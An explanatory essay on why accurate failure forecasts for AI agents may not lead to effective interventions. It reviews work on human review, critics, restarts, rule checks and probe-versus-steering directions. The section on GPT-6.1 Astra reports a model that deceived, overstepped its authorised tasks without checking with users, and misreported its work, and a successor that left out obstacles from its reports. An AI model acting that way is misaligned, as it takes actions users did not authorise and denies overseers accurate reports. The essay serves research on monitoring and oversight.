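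Records of past failures can supply p, but e is a causal quantity. In terms of potential outcomes, e is the share of cases failing without review (Y₀ = 1) that would succeed with it (Y₁ = 0). Records of unreviewed work contain only Y₀. If the records also contain reviewed work, somebody chose which work to review, so comparing reviewed with unreviewed work has the same problem as the comparison with the checking step. An experiment that assigns review at random can estimate e. The rule also assumes that reviewers never spoil work that would have succeeded, which is not safe to assume of every intervention.

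An operator who knows e for each case can calculate epL and compare it with c. If the operator doesn't know e but has reason to think it is the same for every case, they can still rank the cases by p, because ranking by ep would give the same order. A team that can review only 50 cases a day should therefore take the 50 riskiest, though it can't tell whether reviewing any of them is worth the money.

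The problem arises when e is unknown and varies. Here are two invented kinds of case, again with c = $10 and L = $100. In the first, the agent has tried to fix a very hard bug, and a reviewer can rarely tell a wrong fix from a right one. In the second, the agent is about to delete files, and a reviewer can usually see at a glance whether the user still needs them.

| | Hard bug | File deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
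| Probability of failure, p | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Share of failures prevented, e | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of failure with review | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Loss avoided per review, epL | $9 | $32 |
| Gain after paying for the review | −$1 | $22 |

Suppose two teams use the same perfectly calibrated forecaster, and each has 100 hard bugs, 100 file deletions and time for 100 reviews. One team follows the risk scores and reviews all the hard bugs. It spends $1,000 to prevent nine failures that would have cost $900 in total. The other team reviews the file deletions instead and prevents 32 failures.

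The hard bugs have the same p and e as retries on the hard issues in Shi and Assunção's toy world. High p and low e may often go together for human review too, because whatever makes a task hard for the agent can also make its result hard for a person to check.

### What to measure

So far there has been only one possible action. When there are several, the operator also has to find out which one suits the case, and a measurement that predicts failure well may be a poor guide to that. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024) study this in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, using a model of a college that wants its first-year students to return for a second year. Some students are at risk of leaving because they work long hours, and financial aid would help them. Others have not grasped the calculus their courses require, and tutoring would help them. Midterm grades reflect both problems,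 so they predict well who will leave, but a calculus test or a question about the student's job is more useful for choosing between aid and tutoring.

Liu and colleagues give every measurement a prediction value and an action value. The prediction value rises as the expected error of the best possible forecast from that measurement falls. The action value is the expected improvement in outcomes from using the measurement to choose the best action for each case, minus the cost of acting. AUROC and calibration concern prediction value.

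Their simplest example has two hidden states, which here can stand for having enough time and knowing the calculus. A student returns only if both are present. If each is independently missing with probability 25%, then out of 160 students, 90 have both, 30 lack only time, 30 lack only calculus and 10 lack both, so 70 will leave. The college can fix one problem per student, and each action costs 0.3, where keeping a student is worth 1. It can make only one kind of measurement.

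| What the college measures | Outcomes predicted correctly | Best policy | Students kept | Value after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the student will leave | 160 of 160 | Tutor all 70 who will leave | 30 | 9 |
| Whether the student has time | 130 of 160 | Give aid to the 40 without time | 30 | 18 |
| Whether the student has time but lacks calculus | 120 of 160 | Tutor those 30 | 30 | 21 |

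In this example, the more accurate a forecast is, the less valuable it is. A perfect forecast of who will leave still helps the college avoid tutoring the 90 students who need no help. But the college then tutors 40 students who will leave even with tutoring.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version for cases where every state and outcome is 0 or 1. Knowing the outcome has the highest possible action value if a single action, which they call a sufficient action, produces success whatever the hidden states are. Otherwise, some other measurement is strictly better, as long as acting costs less than a success is worth. In the review rule, a sufficient action has e = 1 for every case. An agent's operator would have a sufficient action if a human expert could complete every task that the agent fails.

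The theorem's short proof shows why it is of limited use to a practitioner. The proof constructs the better measurement to pick out exactly the failures that the chosen action would fix. Such a measurement always exists mathematically, but there may be no known way to take it. The model also assumes that the person deciding already knows how the hidden states produce the outcome, but working that out is most of the difficulty with AI agents.

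Liu and colleagues extend the result to sets of measurements, where forecasts do somewhat better. Suppose no student lacks both time and calculus. A college that knows who will leave and who has time but lacks calculus can tutor the second group and give aid to everyone else who will leave. No other set of measurements would work better. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a forecast of failure and a test of whether the issue is too hard, the model too weak or the run unlucky.

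### Early warnings in schools

Accurate risk scores changed little in Wisconsin's public schools. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to predict who was at risk of not graduating. It came with no guidance on how schools should help the pupils it identified. Perdomo and colleagues studied the system's effects in 2023. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Perdomo co-wrote, summarises the effects on student success as weak or null.

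That study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. A null result also doesn't show which step between prediction and outcome failed. Schools may have ignored the scores, or they may have had nothing effective to offer.

Other early-warning programmes have done better. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues (2017) that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. The Georgia State trial tested advice and data together, so its result can't be credited to the predictions alone. The contrast with Wisconsin is consistent with the idea that the help following a warning matters more than the warning's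 accuracy, but the two programmes had different students and methods, so comparing them can't establish this.

Estimating effects instead of risks does not guarantee success either. In another trial that Liu, Raji and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

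### Is the right order enough?

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that somebody choosing between actions needs to know only which is best. This doesn't require an accurate estimate of every action's effect on every case, though the argument so far may seem to.

Suppose an intervention would reduce a task's failure rate by 2 points and has no drawbacks. One model estimates a reduction of 10 points, and another estimates an increase of half a point. The first estimate is much further from the truth, but it leads to the right decision and the second does not. Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore evaluate a decision rule by its regret, the average gap between the outcome of the best action and that of the action the rule picks. An error in an estimated effect adds to regret only if it changes the choice.

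Confounded records are therefore more useful for making a decision than for measuring an effect. A company may have millions of records from ordinary business and only a small randomised experiment. The records give a biased but steady estimate, while the experiment gives an unbiased one that could be far off by chance. If the bias doesn't push the estimate across the decision threshold, the records can lead to the right choice more often than the experiment. Bias even helps when it moves the estimate further from the threshold on the correct side. But nobody can tell the size or direction of the bias from the records alone, so relying on them is a gamble without outside information about it.

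Fernández-Loría and Provost go further and defend the common business practice of targeting people by predicted outcomes, without a causal model. Their evidence comes from Criteo, an advertising company that showed an ad to a random 85% of about 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to estimate how much the ad raised each user's chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. They trained an ordinary decision tree to predict who would convert without the ad, using only users who had not seen it, so this tree had less than a sixth as much training data. On the held-out fifth of the data, targeting users by the ordinary predictions produced at least as many conversions as targeting them by estimated effects, however many users were targeted.

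Their explanation is that the ad had the most effect on the users most likely to buy, and that purchases are much easier to predict than effects. They expect outcome predictions to work well when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the predictions are used only to rank people. They also report that the practice has failed in customer retention, where an offer meant to keep customers can drive some of them away.

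Risk scores for AI systems clearly meet the second condition, since failures are easier to record than effects. Whether they meet the first depends on how much p and e vary. If case A is riskier than case B, reviewing B is still the better choice when e for B divided by e for A is greater than p for A divided by p for B. For the hard bug and the file deletion, the first ratio is 8 and the second is 2.25, so the risk ranking is wrong. For the checking step in the earlier example, the risk ranking is right. Checking halves failures on easy tasks and cuts them by a fifth on hard ones, so e is 0.5 for easy tasks and 0.2 for hard ones, assuming that checking never turns a success into a failure. The first ratio is then 2.5 and the second is 5, because hard tasks are five times as risky, so checking a hard task prevents more failures than checking an easy one.

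This suggests that risk scores are safest for ranking cases when failures are rare and the risks are very unequal. If one conversation has a 5% chance of a harmful reply and another has a 0.05% chance, review would have to be more than a hundred times as effective on the second for the ranking to mislead. The ranking is less reliable for agents that fail on half of their tasks. If most tasks have a risk between 40% and 90%, those risks differ by a factor of 2.25 at most, so ordinary variation in effectiveness (e) can make the lower-risk task the better one to intervene on.

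An operator can also use a forecast to rule out some reviews without knowing e. Since e can't exceed 1, a review costs more than it is expected to save whenever p is below c/L. With a $10 review and a $100 loss, the operator can skip review for every case with a risk under 10%. This requires a calibrated forecast, because a score that only ranks cases doesn't show which ones fall below that threshold.

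None of this helps an operator choose between different actions for the same case, such as retrying, using a stronger model or handing the case to a human. The Criteo example has only one action, showing an ad, and the decision is who should see it. Training a separate forecast for each action requires data on the results of that action in comparable cases.

Fernández-Loría and Provost still recommend randomised tests of any targeting rule, including rules based on plain outcome predictions. They point out that testing a rule usually takes much less data than training a model of effects. Their comparison was possible only because Criteo had assigned the ad at random. An operator could reasonably start by reviewing the riskiest cases and run a small experiment to find out whether that works.

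### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and repairing it

OpenAI recently faced both kinds of decision about one model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release on September 28 after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

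There is little public evidence about OpenAI's reported decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release. Most accounts repeat a Wall Street Journal report that drew on Jain's remarks, although *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. The coverage gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model did or how well the tests would have predicted its behaviour in public use.

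Even so, the decision to withhold the model is of the umbrella type. Withholding it prevents all the misbehaviour that its public release would have caused, so e is 1 and OpenAI knows this without an experiment. What OpenAI had to predict was how often the model would misbehave if released, compared with the model that customers would otherwise go on using. It also had to put a value on what those customers would miss. The new model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", such as giving up when a task becomes hard, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports. OpenAI did not need to know why the model overstepped its limits. (Withholding a model from the public does nothing about misbehaviour during a company's own use of it.)

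Repairing the model is closer to the rain dance. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the deterioration while it keeps refining the underlying model. The tests that justified withholding the model leave several explanations open. Training that rewards finished tasks might have taught the model both to persist and to overstep. If so, changing the rewards could reduce the overstepping but bring back the laziness. Or the model might fail to detect where its permission ends. In that case, clearer instructions or a software check before each use of an outside tool could help without bringing back the laziness. Both explanations are conjectures, and even an accurate measurement of how often the model oversteps would fit either. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains hard to keep an agent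 within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A repair therefore has to be judged by its effect on both overstepping and persistence, which OpenAI could measure by building each candidate repair and running the same tests on it.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may differ in many ways, so comparing them can't identify which change in training made the reporting worse.

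## Does acting on an accurate alarm prevent the failure?

Acting on an accurate alarm can make an agent fail more often. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic that had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When its alarms triggered interventions, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points.

The researchers ran three agents, built on the language models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, with and without the critic. The tasks were 100 HotPotQA questions that require combining several facts, 30 GAIA tasks that require web browsing and other tools, and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The critic had trained on runs from the first two benchmarks but not ALFWorld. The researchers tested four versions of the intervention, pairing each response to an alarm (undoing the latest action or adding a warning) with either the critic's raw probabilities or recalibrated ones.

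### Recoveries and disruptions

Each task has one outcome without the critic and one with it, so N tasks fall into four groups.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails without it | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without it | B (disruptions) | D |

Let p be the failure rate without the critic, (A + C)/N. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that succeed with the critic, C/(A + C). The disruption rate d is the share of successes that fail with it, B/(B + D). The success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C = N·p·r and B = N·(1 − p)·d, this equals

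change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r + p·d is greater than d, which means

p > d / (r + d)

In one pass through the HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 of 100 without the critic. The critic's interventions recovered 7 of those failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so the recovery rate r was 0.17 and the disruption rate d was 0.19. At those rates, the intervention would help only if the model failed more than 53% of the time. With a failure rate of 42%, it caused a net loss of four successes.

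Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d in a pilot of about 50 tasks before deploying any such intervention. Their own pilot, with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The agent's failure rate, p, was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. Undoing actions raised success by 4.7 points in the pilot, but by only 1.1 or 2.1 points on all 202 tasks, depending on calibration.

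The intervention helped on ALFWorld even though it turned more than half of the agent's successes into failures, because the agent had few successes to lose. The ratio of d to r was 4.7 there and 1.1 in the HotPotQA example, where the intervention did harm. Following the paper's advice to prefer other methods whenever d exceeds r would therefore have ruled out the intervention in the one case where it helped.

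A pilot of this size can detect a 26-point drop, but it can't determine whether an intervention helps when the effect is small. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) in which the critic disrupted nine of 16 successes and recovered 16 of 134 failures. If those counts are right, the estimate of d rests on 16 runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. If each of the 25 changed outcomes were equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, a split at least as favourable as 16 to 9 would still occur about 11% of the time.

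The condition also can't be wrong on the tasks used to measure r and d, because there it holds exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. It makes a prediction only when someone applies those rates to new tasks, and the researchers warn against applying them to a different kind of task.

Chance probably accounts for part of both rates. Qwen-3-8B solves 57% of the HotPotQA questions in one run and 68% at least once in two runs. So with no critic involved, about 11 questions in 100 go from failure to success on a second run, and about as many go from success to failure. Unless the paired runs made the same random choices up to the first alarm, some of the "recoveries" and "disruptions" are due to this random variation. It cancels out in the overall change in success but inflates both r and d.

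### Results on three benchmarks

The critic did most harm to MiniMax-M2.1, and its only gains were small ones on ALFWorld. Changes in this table are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Change, best version | Change, worst version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
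| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

Many of these changes are within the noise. The researchers estimate that their experiments could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. The losses for MiniMax-M2.1 are far larger than these thresholds. The gain of 2.8 points is below all three, and it is the best of four versions. Its p-value is 0.014, while a standard correction for four tests would require less than 0.0125. The researchers call the gain "directional evidence", which seems right.

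MiniMax-M2.1 often failed under the critic because it never answered. On HotPotQA, the share of runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. One interruption tends to lead to another until the agent runs out of steps. In an example from Qwen-3-8B, the agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, the agent began a search that set off another alarm, and the run ended without an answer.

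According to the paper, every disruption hit a task that the agent alone would have solved within its first two steps. The paper therefore advises against intervening that early and estimates that this rule saves 2 to 3 points. The rule doesn't always help, though. On ALFWorld, restricting Qwen-3-8B's interventions to later steps eliminated the gain. Warnings left success at 5.8%, and undoing actions lowered it to 4.3%.

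### How much does the critic's accuracy matter?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters less than how well the agent copes with being corrected. Their best evidence is a comparison with random timing, again for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. The agent succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% when the critic chose when to undo its actions, and 49% when actions were undone at the same rate but at random moments. The critic's timing seems to have helped very little. However, the same version of the critic averages 54.7% over three runs elsewhere in the paper, which would put it nearly six points ahead of random timing.

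Changing the alarm threshold did not help either. Across six values from 0.4 to 0.9, success ranged from 43% to 54%. The highest threshold should interrupt least and so come closest to the 57% achieved without interruptions, but it gave 48%, so part of this variation is probably noise. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failures no better than the small one. More informative warnings, written by the agent's own model, raised success from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

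The case against their conclusion comes from their own estimate of what a perfect forecast would achieve. If the critic interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, d would be zero and the change in success would be p·r. For the version that undoes actions after recalibrated alarms, the change on HotPotQA would go from −2.3 to +7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, from −1.6 to +4.7 for GLM-4.7, and from −25.5 to +4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Perfect accuracy would thus be worth almost 30 points to the agent that suffered most. It matters a great deal for avoiding harm, while r limits how much good the intervention can do. (A perfect forecast may be impossible if outcomes are partly random.)

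Both rates, r and d, also depend on the critic. Suppose the alarm sounds in a share a of the runs that would fail and a share f of the runs that would succeed. If interrupting those runs saves a share s of the failing ones and ruins a share h of the successful ones, then r = a·s and d = f·h. The critic determines a and f, while the agent and the type of intervention mostly determine s and h.

In practice, f was high. During the HotPotQA pass described above, the critic interrupted 78 of the 100 runs at least three times, though the agent alone would have failed only 42. The critic must therefore have raised an alarm on at least 36 (62%) of the 58 tasks the agent would have solved. A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still raise this many false alarms. That figure comes from scoring individual steps from only 21 tasks, where long failing runs probably supplied most of the steps, and a high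 AUROC across different tasks may mainly reflect which tasks are hard. In a live run, a single step above the threshold triggers an alarm.

The agents differ in how well they cope with interruptions. With raw probabilities, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 about 2.5 times per task and MiniMax-M2.1 about 2.8 times. On HotPotQA, undoing actions this often did not lower GLM-4.7's performance but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's by 26 points. Recalibration then cut GLM-4.7's interruptions by 71% and MiniMax-M2.1's by 3%, so the recalibrated critic interrupted MiniMax-M2.1 much more often than GLM-4.7.

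The paper doesn't give reliable values of r and d for the two question-answering benchmarks. It claims that MiniMax-M2.1 loses 7.3 tasks for each one it recovers, but its table of counts lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. For GLM-4.7, the table lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a gain of 14 points, but the measured changes were zero or negative. The success rates don't depend on these counts. However, this is a preprint from one company, Writer, with one agent framework and two simple interventions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other systems.

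### Stopping a run, or choosing between finished ones

An operator can save computation by stopping a doomed run, without having to repair it. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to do this from the issue and the agent's last eight steps, using coding runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B. They tested it with four models on 100 other issues from SWE-bench Verified, setting the threshold so that it would stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens.

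The largest saving is with Qwen3.6-27B, which solves 66.6% of the issues when its runs aren't stopped early. The monitor stops 13.4% of its runs, about a quarter of which would have succeeded. This lowers the success rate by 3.2 percentage points and the tokens used per solved issue by about 16%. A rule based only on the number of steps a run has taken would save 11.4% of the tokens, more than half as much as the monitor saves.

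Choosing which tasks to attempt may be a better way to save tokens than stopping runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in simulations that it made better use of a fixed budget.

Early stopping can make an agent's reported results look better even when the agent solves fewer issues. *Learn then Bet* (2026) tests a monitor on a small coding agent and reports that it saves 34% of tokens and raises "output precision" from 18.33% to 21.59%, while wrongly stopping 13.64% of successful runs. These percentages match 22 successes in 120 runs without the monitor and 19 successes in 88 finished runs with it, a loss of three successes. Precision still rises because the monitor stops a larger share of failing runs than of successful ones.

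Another option is to run the agent twice to completion and keep the better result, which can't disrupt a run in progress. Vasudev and colleagues estimate how much a perfect choice between two runs would gain on HotPotQA. Their text gives 11 to 17 points, but their table gives 6.7 to 11.0, which is consistent with the success rates beside it. Even by the lower figures, all three agents would gain more from this than from perfectly targeted interruptions.

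This method requires a second run and a way to recognise the better answer. The critic was not much help in choosing between answers. When one run had succeeded and the other had failed, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, though these samples are too small to show much.

### Two ways to restart after the same alarm

The operator can also use the savings from stopping a run to try again. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of restart, this time with a separate monitor for each model. Both start a new conversation, but only one offers the agent the code edits from the stopped run. The software tells the agent that nobody has verified these edits, and the agent can inspect, apply or ignore them.

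The monitor was allowed to stop up to 25% of successful runs so that it would catch more failures. With Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped 38.8 of every 100 runs. About 22.8 of those would have failed, and 16.0 would have succeeded. Applying the published recovery and loss rates to these two groups gives the following results per 100 runs.

| Restart | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Net gain | Extra tokens |
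| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 | 18.2% |
| With the earlier edits | 6.6 | 1.4 | +5.2 | 43.8% |

Restarting from scratch gained almost nothing because the losses nearly cancelled out the recoveries. Restarting with the edits kept led to more recoveries and fewer losses. Across three models and two thresholds, restarts from scratch gained 0.2 to 2.6 points, and restarts that kept the edits gained 3.0 to 5.2.

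Since the alarms were the same, the forecaster's accuracy can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, because the second method lets a stopped run continue until its edits settle. All the results come from one benchmark and one agent framework.

Wang and colleagues also tested an existing system that sends the agent written corrections from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It raised the success rate of a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. This fits the recovery and disruption formula, in which an agent that already succeeds more often has more successful runs that corrections could disrupt.

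### Repairs that worked

The clearest success comes from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), which tested small agents on tasks that required them to collect figures with tools and report a total. One check recomputed the total from the agent's tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. In 120 runs, the checks caught 96% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 successful runs. A statistical monitor of the agent's behaviour caught 54% of the failures and flagged 17% of the successful runs.

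Dubey then rolled each of the 55 flagged runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. A plain retry from there recovered 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). A message that also gave the check's findings, including the correct total in about half the cases, recovered only 36%. With the message that named only the failed check, success across all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, with no disruptions to offset the recoveries.

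The plain retry is a useful control because it separates the effect of the message from the effect of simply trying again. The study is small, and its single author wrote the checks after looking at failures in these same runs. In 120 later runs, the unchanged checks again flagged no successful runs. However, they work only for tasks with something to recompute or check off a list. In a few further trials where the tools were broken, retrying returned the same bad result.

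A check can also act before any damage occurs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short programs that inspect a proposed tool call and block it if it would break a rule. These checks raised task success in some cases because the actions they blocked would have corrupted a database beyond repair.

For most agent tasks, nobody can write checks this exact, and a detected error does not always lead to a failure. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and desktop applications. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, usually within a few steps. An alarm for each error would have been accurate, but about half of the alarms would have been unnecessary.

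*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intervenes more selectively. It looks for particular faults, such as an invalid command, a loop or an unsupported claim. It has the agent rewrite an invalid command. For other faults, it retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries of the same kind and uses them to guide the next step. With a 9-billion-parameter model, Sentry raised the average reward on WebShop, a simulated shop, from 0.170 to 0.468, and the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Lite from 20% to 30%.

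To test the guidance itself, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the moment of an intervention and continued each one with and without the guidance. The agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of the runs with guidance and 33.5% of those without. The final score was better with guidance in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101. The final scores are the stronger evidence because they came from the benchmarks, while Sentry's own model judged whether the agent got past the immediate problem.

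Sentry's success depended heavily on checking whether the agent needed help before intervening. Without that check, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent alone. The base agent was also weak, so Sentry had many failures to fix and few successes to disrupt. A larger agent with 120 billion parameters also benefited.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, trained a system to predict both whether an agent would fail and whether a repair would help. They gave an ALFWorld agent outdated information about its surroundings or withheld information, and the repair was to make it look again. From the same point in each run, they recorded what happened with and without a second look. They then trained one model to predict success with the second look and another to predict success without it. A third model estimates whether the agent has received faulty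 information. The system orders a second look only if a fault and a failure both seem likely and the predicted benefit is large enough.

Success on 300 test runs rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, a net gain of nine runs, and the system never interrupted an agent that had received correct information. The faults were artificial, and looking again is an obvious remedy for them.

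## Why can an internal signal that detects a failure be unable to change it?

Most of the interventions so far work from outside the model, by undoing an action, sending a message or ordering a second check. Engineers could intervene more directly by steering the model away from failure along the direction that a probe picks out. This sometimes works, but the direction that best detects a failure is usually not the one that changes it most, partly for geometric reasons.

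### How a detector cancels noise

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activation values. The obvious weights are the mean difference, Δμ, which is the average activation before failures minus the average before successes. But activations also vary for reasons unrelated to failure, and a detector can allow for that. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a table of how much each value varies among cases of the same class and how much each pair of values varies together. The best linear detector has the weights

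w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ lowers the weight on noisy values. It can also put weight on values unrelated to failure that help cancel the noise in values related to it.

In an invented example, a model has two internal features, A and B. On average, A is one unit higher before an error than before a correct step, while B is the same in both cases, so Δμ is (1, 0). Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both rise when the text is technical. The formula gives a detector direction of (1, −0.9).

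B on its own can't predict errors at all. But A and B share most of their noise, so subtracting 0.9 × B from A removes most of it. The variance of the score falls from 1 to

1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

and the gap between the two averages is still 1. For normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.95 for the detector.

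Now suppose that the model's behaviour depends only on A. The table compares a step of length 1 in each direction. (To prevent errors, engineers would take the same steps backwards.)

| Direction of the step | AUROC as a detector | Change in A | Change in B | Change in the detector's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector, (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.74 | −0.67 | 1.35 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

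A step along the detector's direction moves the behaviour only 0.74 times as far, and it also changes B, which the model may need for something else. But anyone who judged the two steps by the detector's score would think the detector's direction worked better.

The loss can be much larger. If B's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1 and the correlation stayed the same, the detector direction would be (1, −9). Its AUROC would still be 0.95, but a unit step along it would move A by only 0.11.

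*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) analyses this problem for brain recordings. It distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the recordings, from a pattern, the way the signal appears in them. A person building a brain–computer interface needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where the activity originates. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. In the example, this turns the filter (1, −0.9) back into a multiple of the mean difference, (1, 0).

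The distinction also matters to engineers who want to delete a signal instead of pushing against it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that deleting the filter direction removes only what one detector uses, so another linear detector can still recover the concept. Deleting the pattern direction removes all the information a linear detector could use. In the example, a new detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.63 after the filter direction, (1, −0.9), is deleted. Deleting the pattern direction, (1, 0), leaves only B, so no detector can beat 0.5.

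The mean difference may not be the better direction for steering. Suppose that later layers of the model do their own noise cancelling, so that behaviour depends on A − 0.9B. A unit step along the detector would then change behaviour by 1.35, while a unit step along the mean difference would change it by only 1. If the later layers instead ignored both features, neither step would change behaviour. All three models could produce exactly the same activations and the same recorded errors, yet they need different interventions.

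### Between the detector and the mean difference

Which of these cases real models resemble is an empirical question. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied it with a family of directions that runs from the detector to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, so λ increases the variance of every feature by the same amount. A small λ gives a direction close to the detector, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-feature example, w(λ) points along (1, −0.9/(1 + λ)). Setting λ to 1, the average variance of the features, gives (1, −0.45), which has an AUROC of 0.87 and moves A by 0.91 per unit step.

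Sadeghi and Becker used 14 such directions in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They estimated directions for truthfulness from true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and directions for sentiment from positive and negative Yelp reviews. They measured how well each direction separated the two classes in held-out texts. They also measured how far adding it to the model's activations shifted the model towards true answers over false ones, or towards positive words over negative ones.

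Stronger steering tends to change everything more, so the researchers compared directions at the strengths that produced the same small side effect. To measure the side effect, they compared the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Matching the side effect this way limits disruption only on unrelated text, so steering could still do more damage on the task itself.

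In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best with λ near τ, the average within-class variance. AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 there and 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The researchers repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations. For each one, they compared the range of directions within one standard error of the best for detection with the corresponding range for steering. The steering range lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference barely affected truthfulness.

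Despite this separation, a good detector doesn't always steer badly. The next table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the effect of the mean difference. In the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from texts that differed from the prompts they steered on. For sentiment, they estimated the directions from up to 120 words of a review but steered on its first 24 words plus an unfinished closing sentence. In a control experiment, they matched the texts to the prompts.

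| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matched texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
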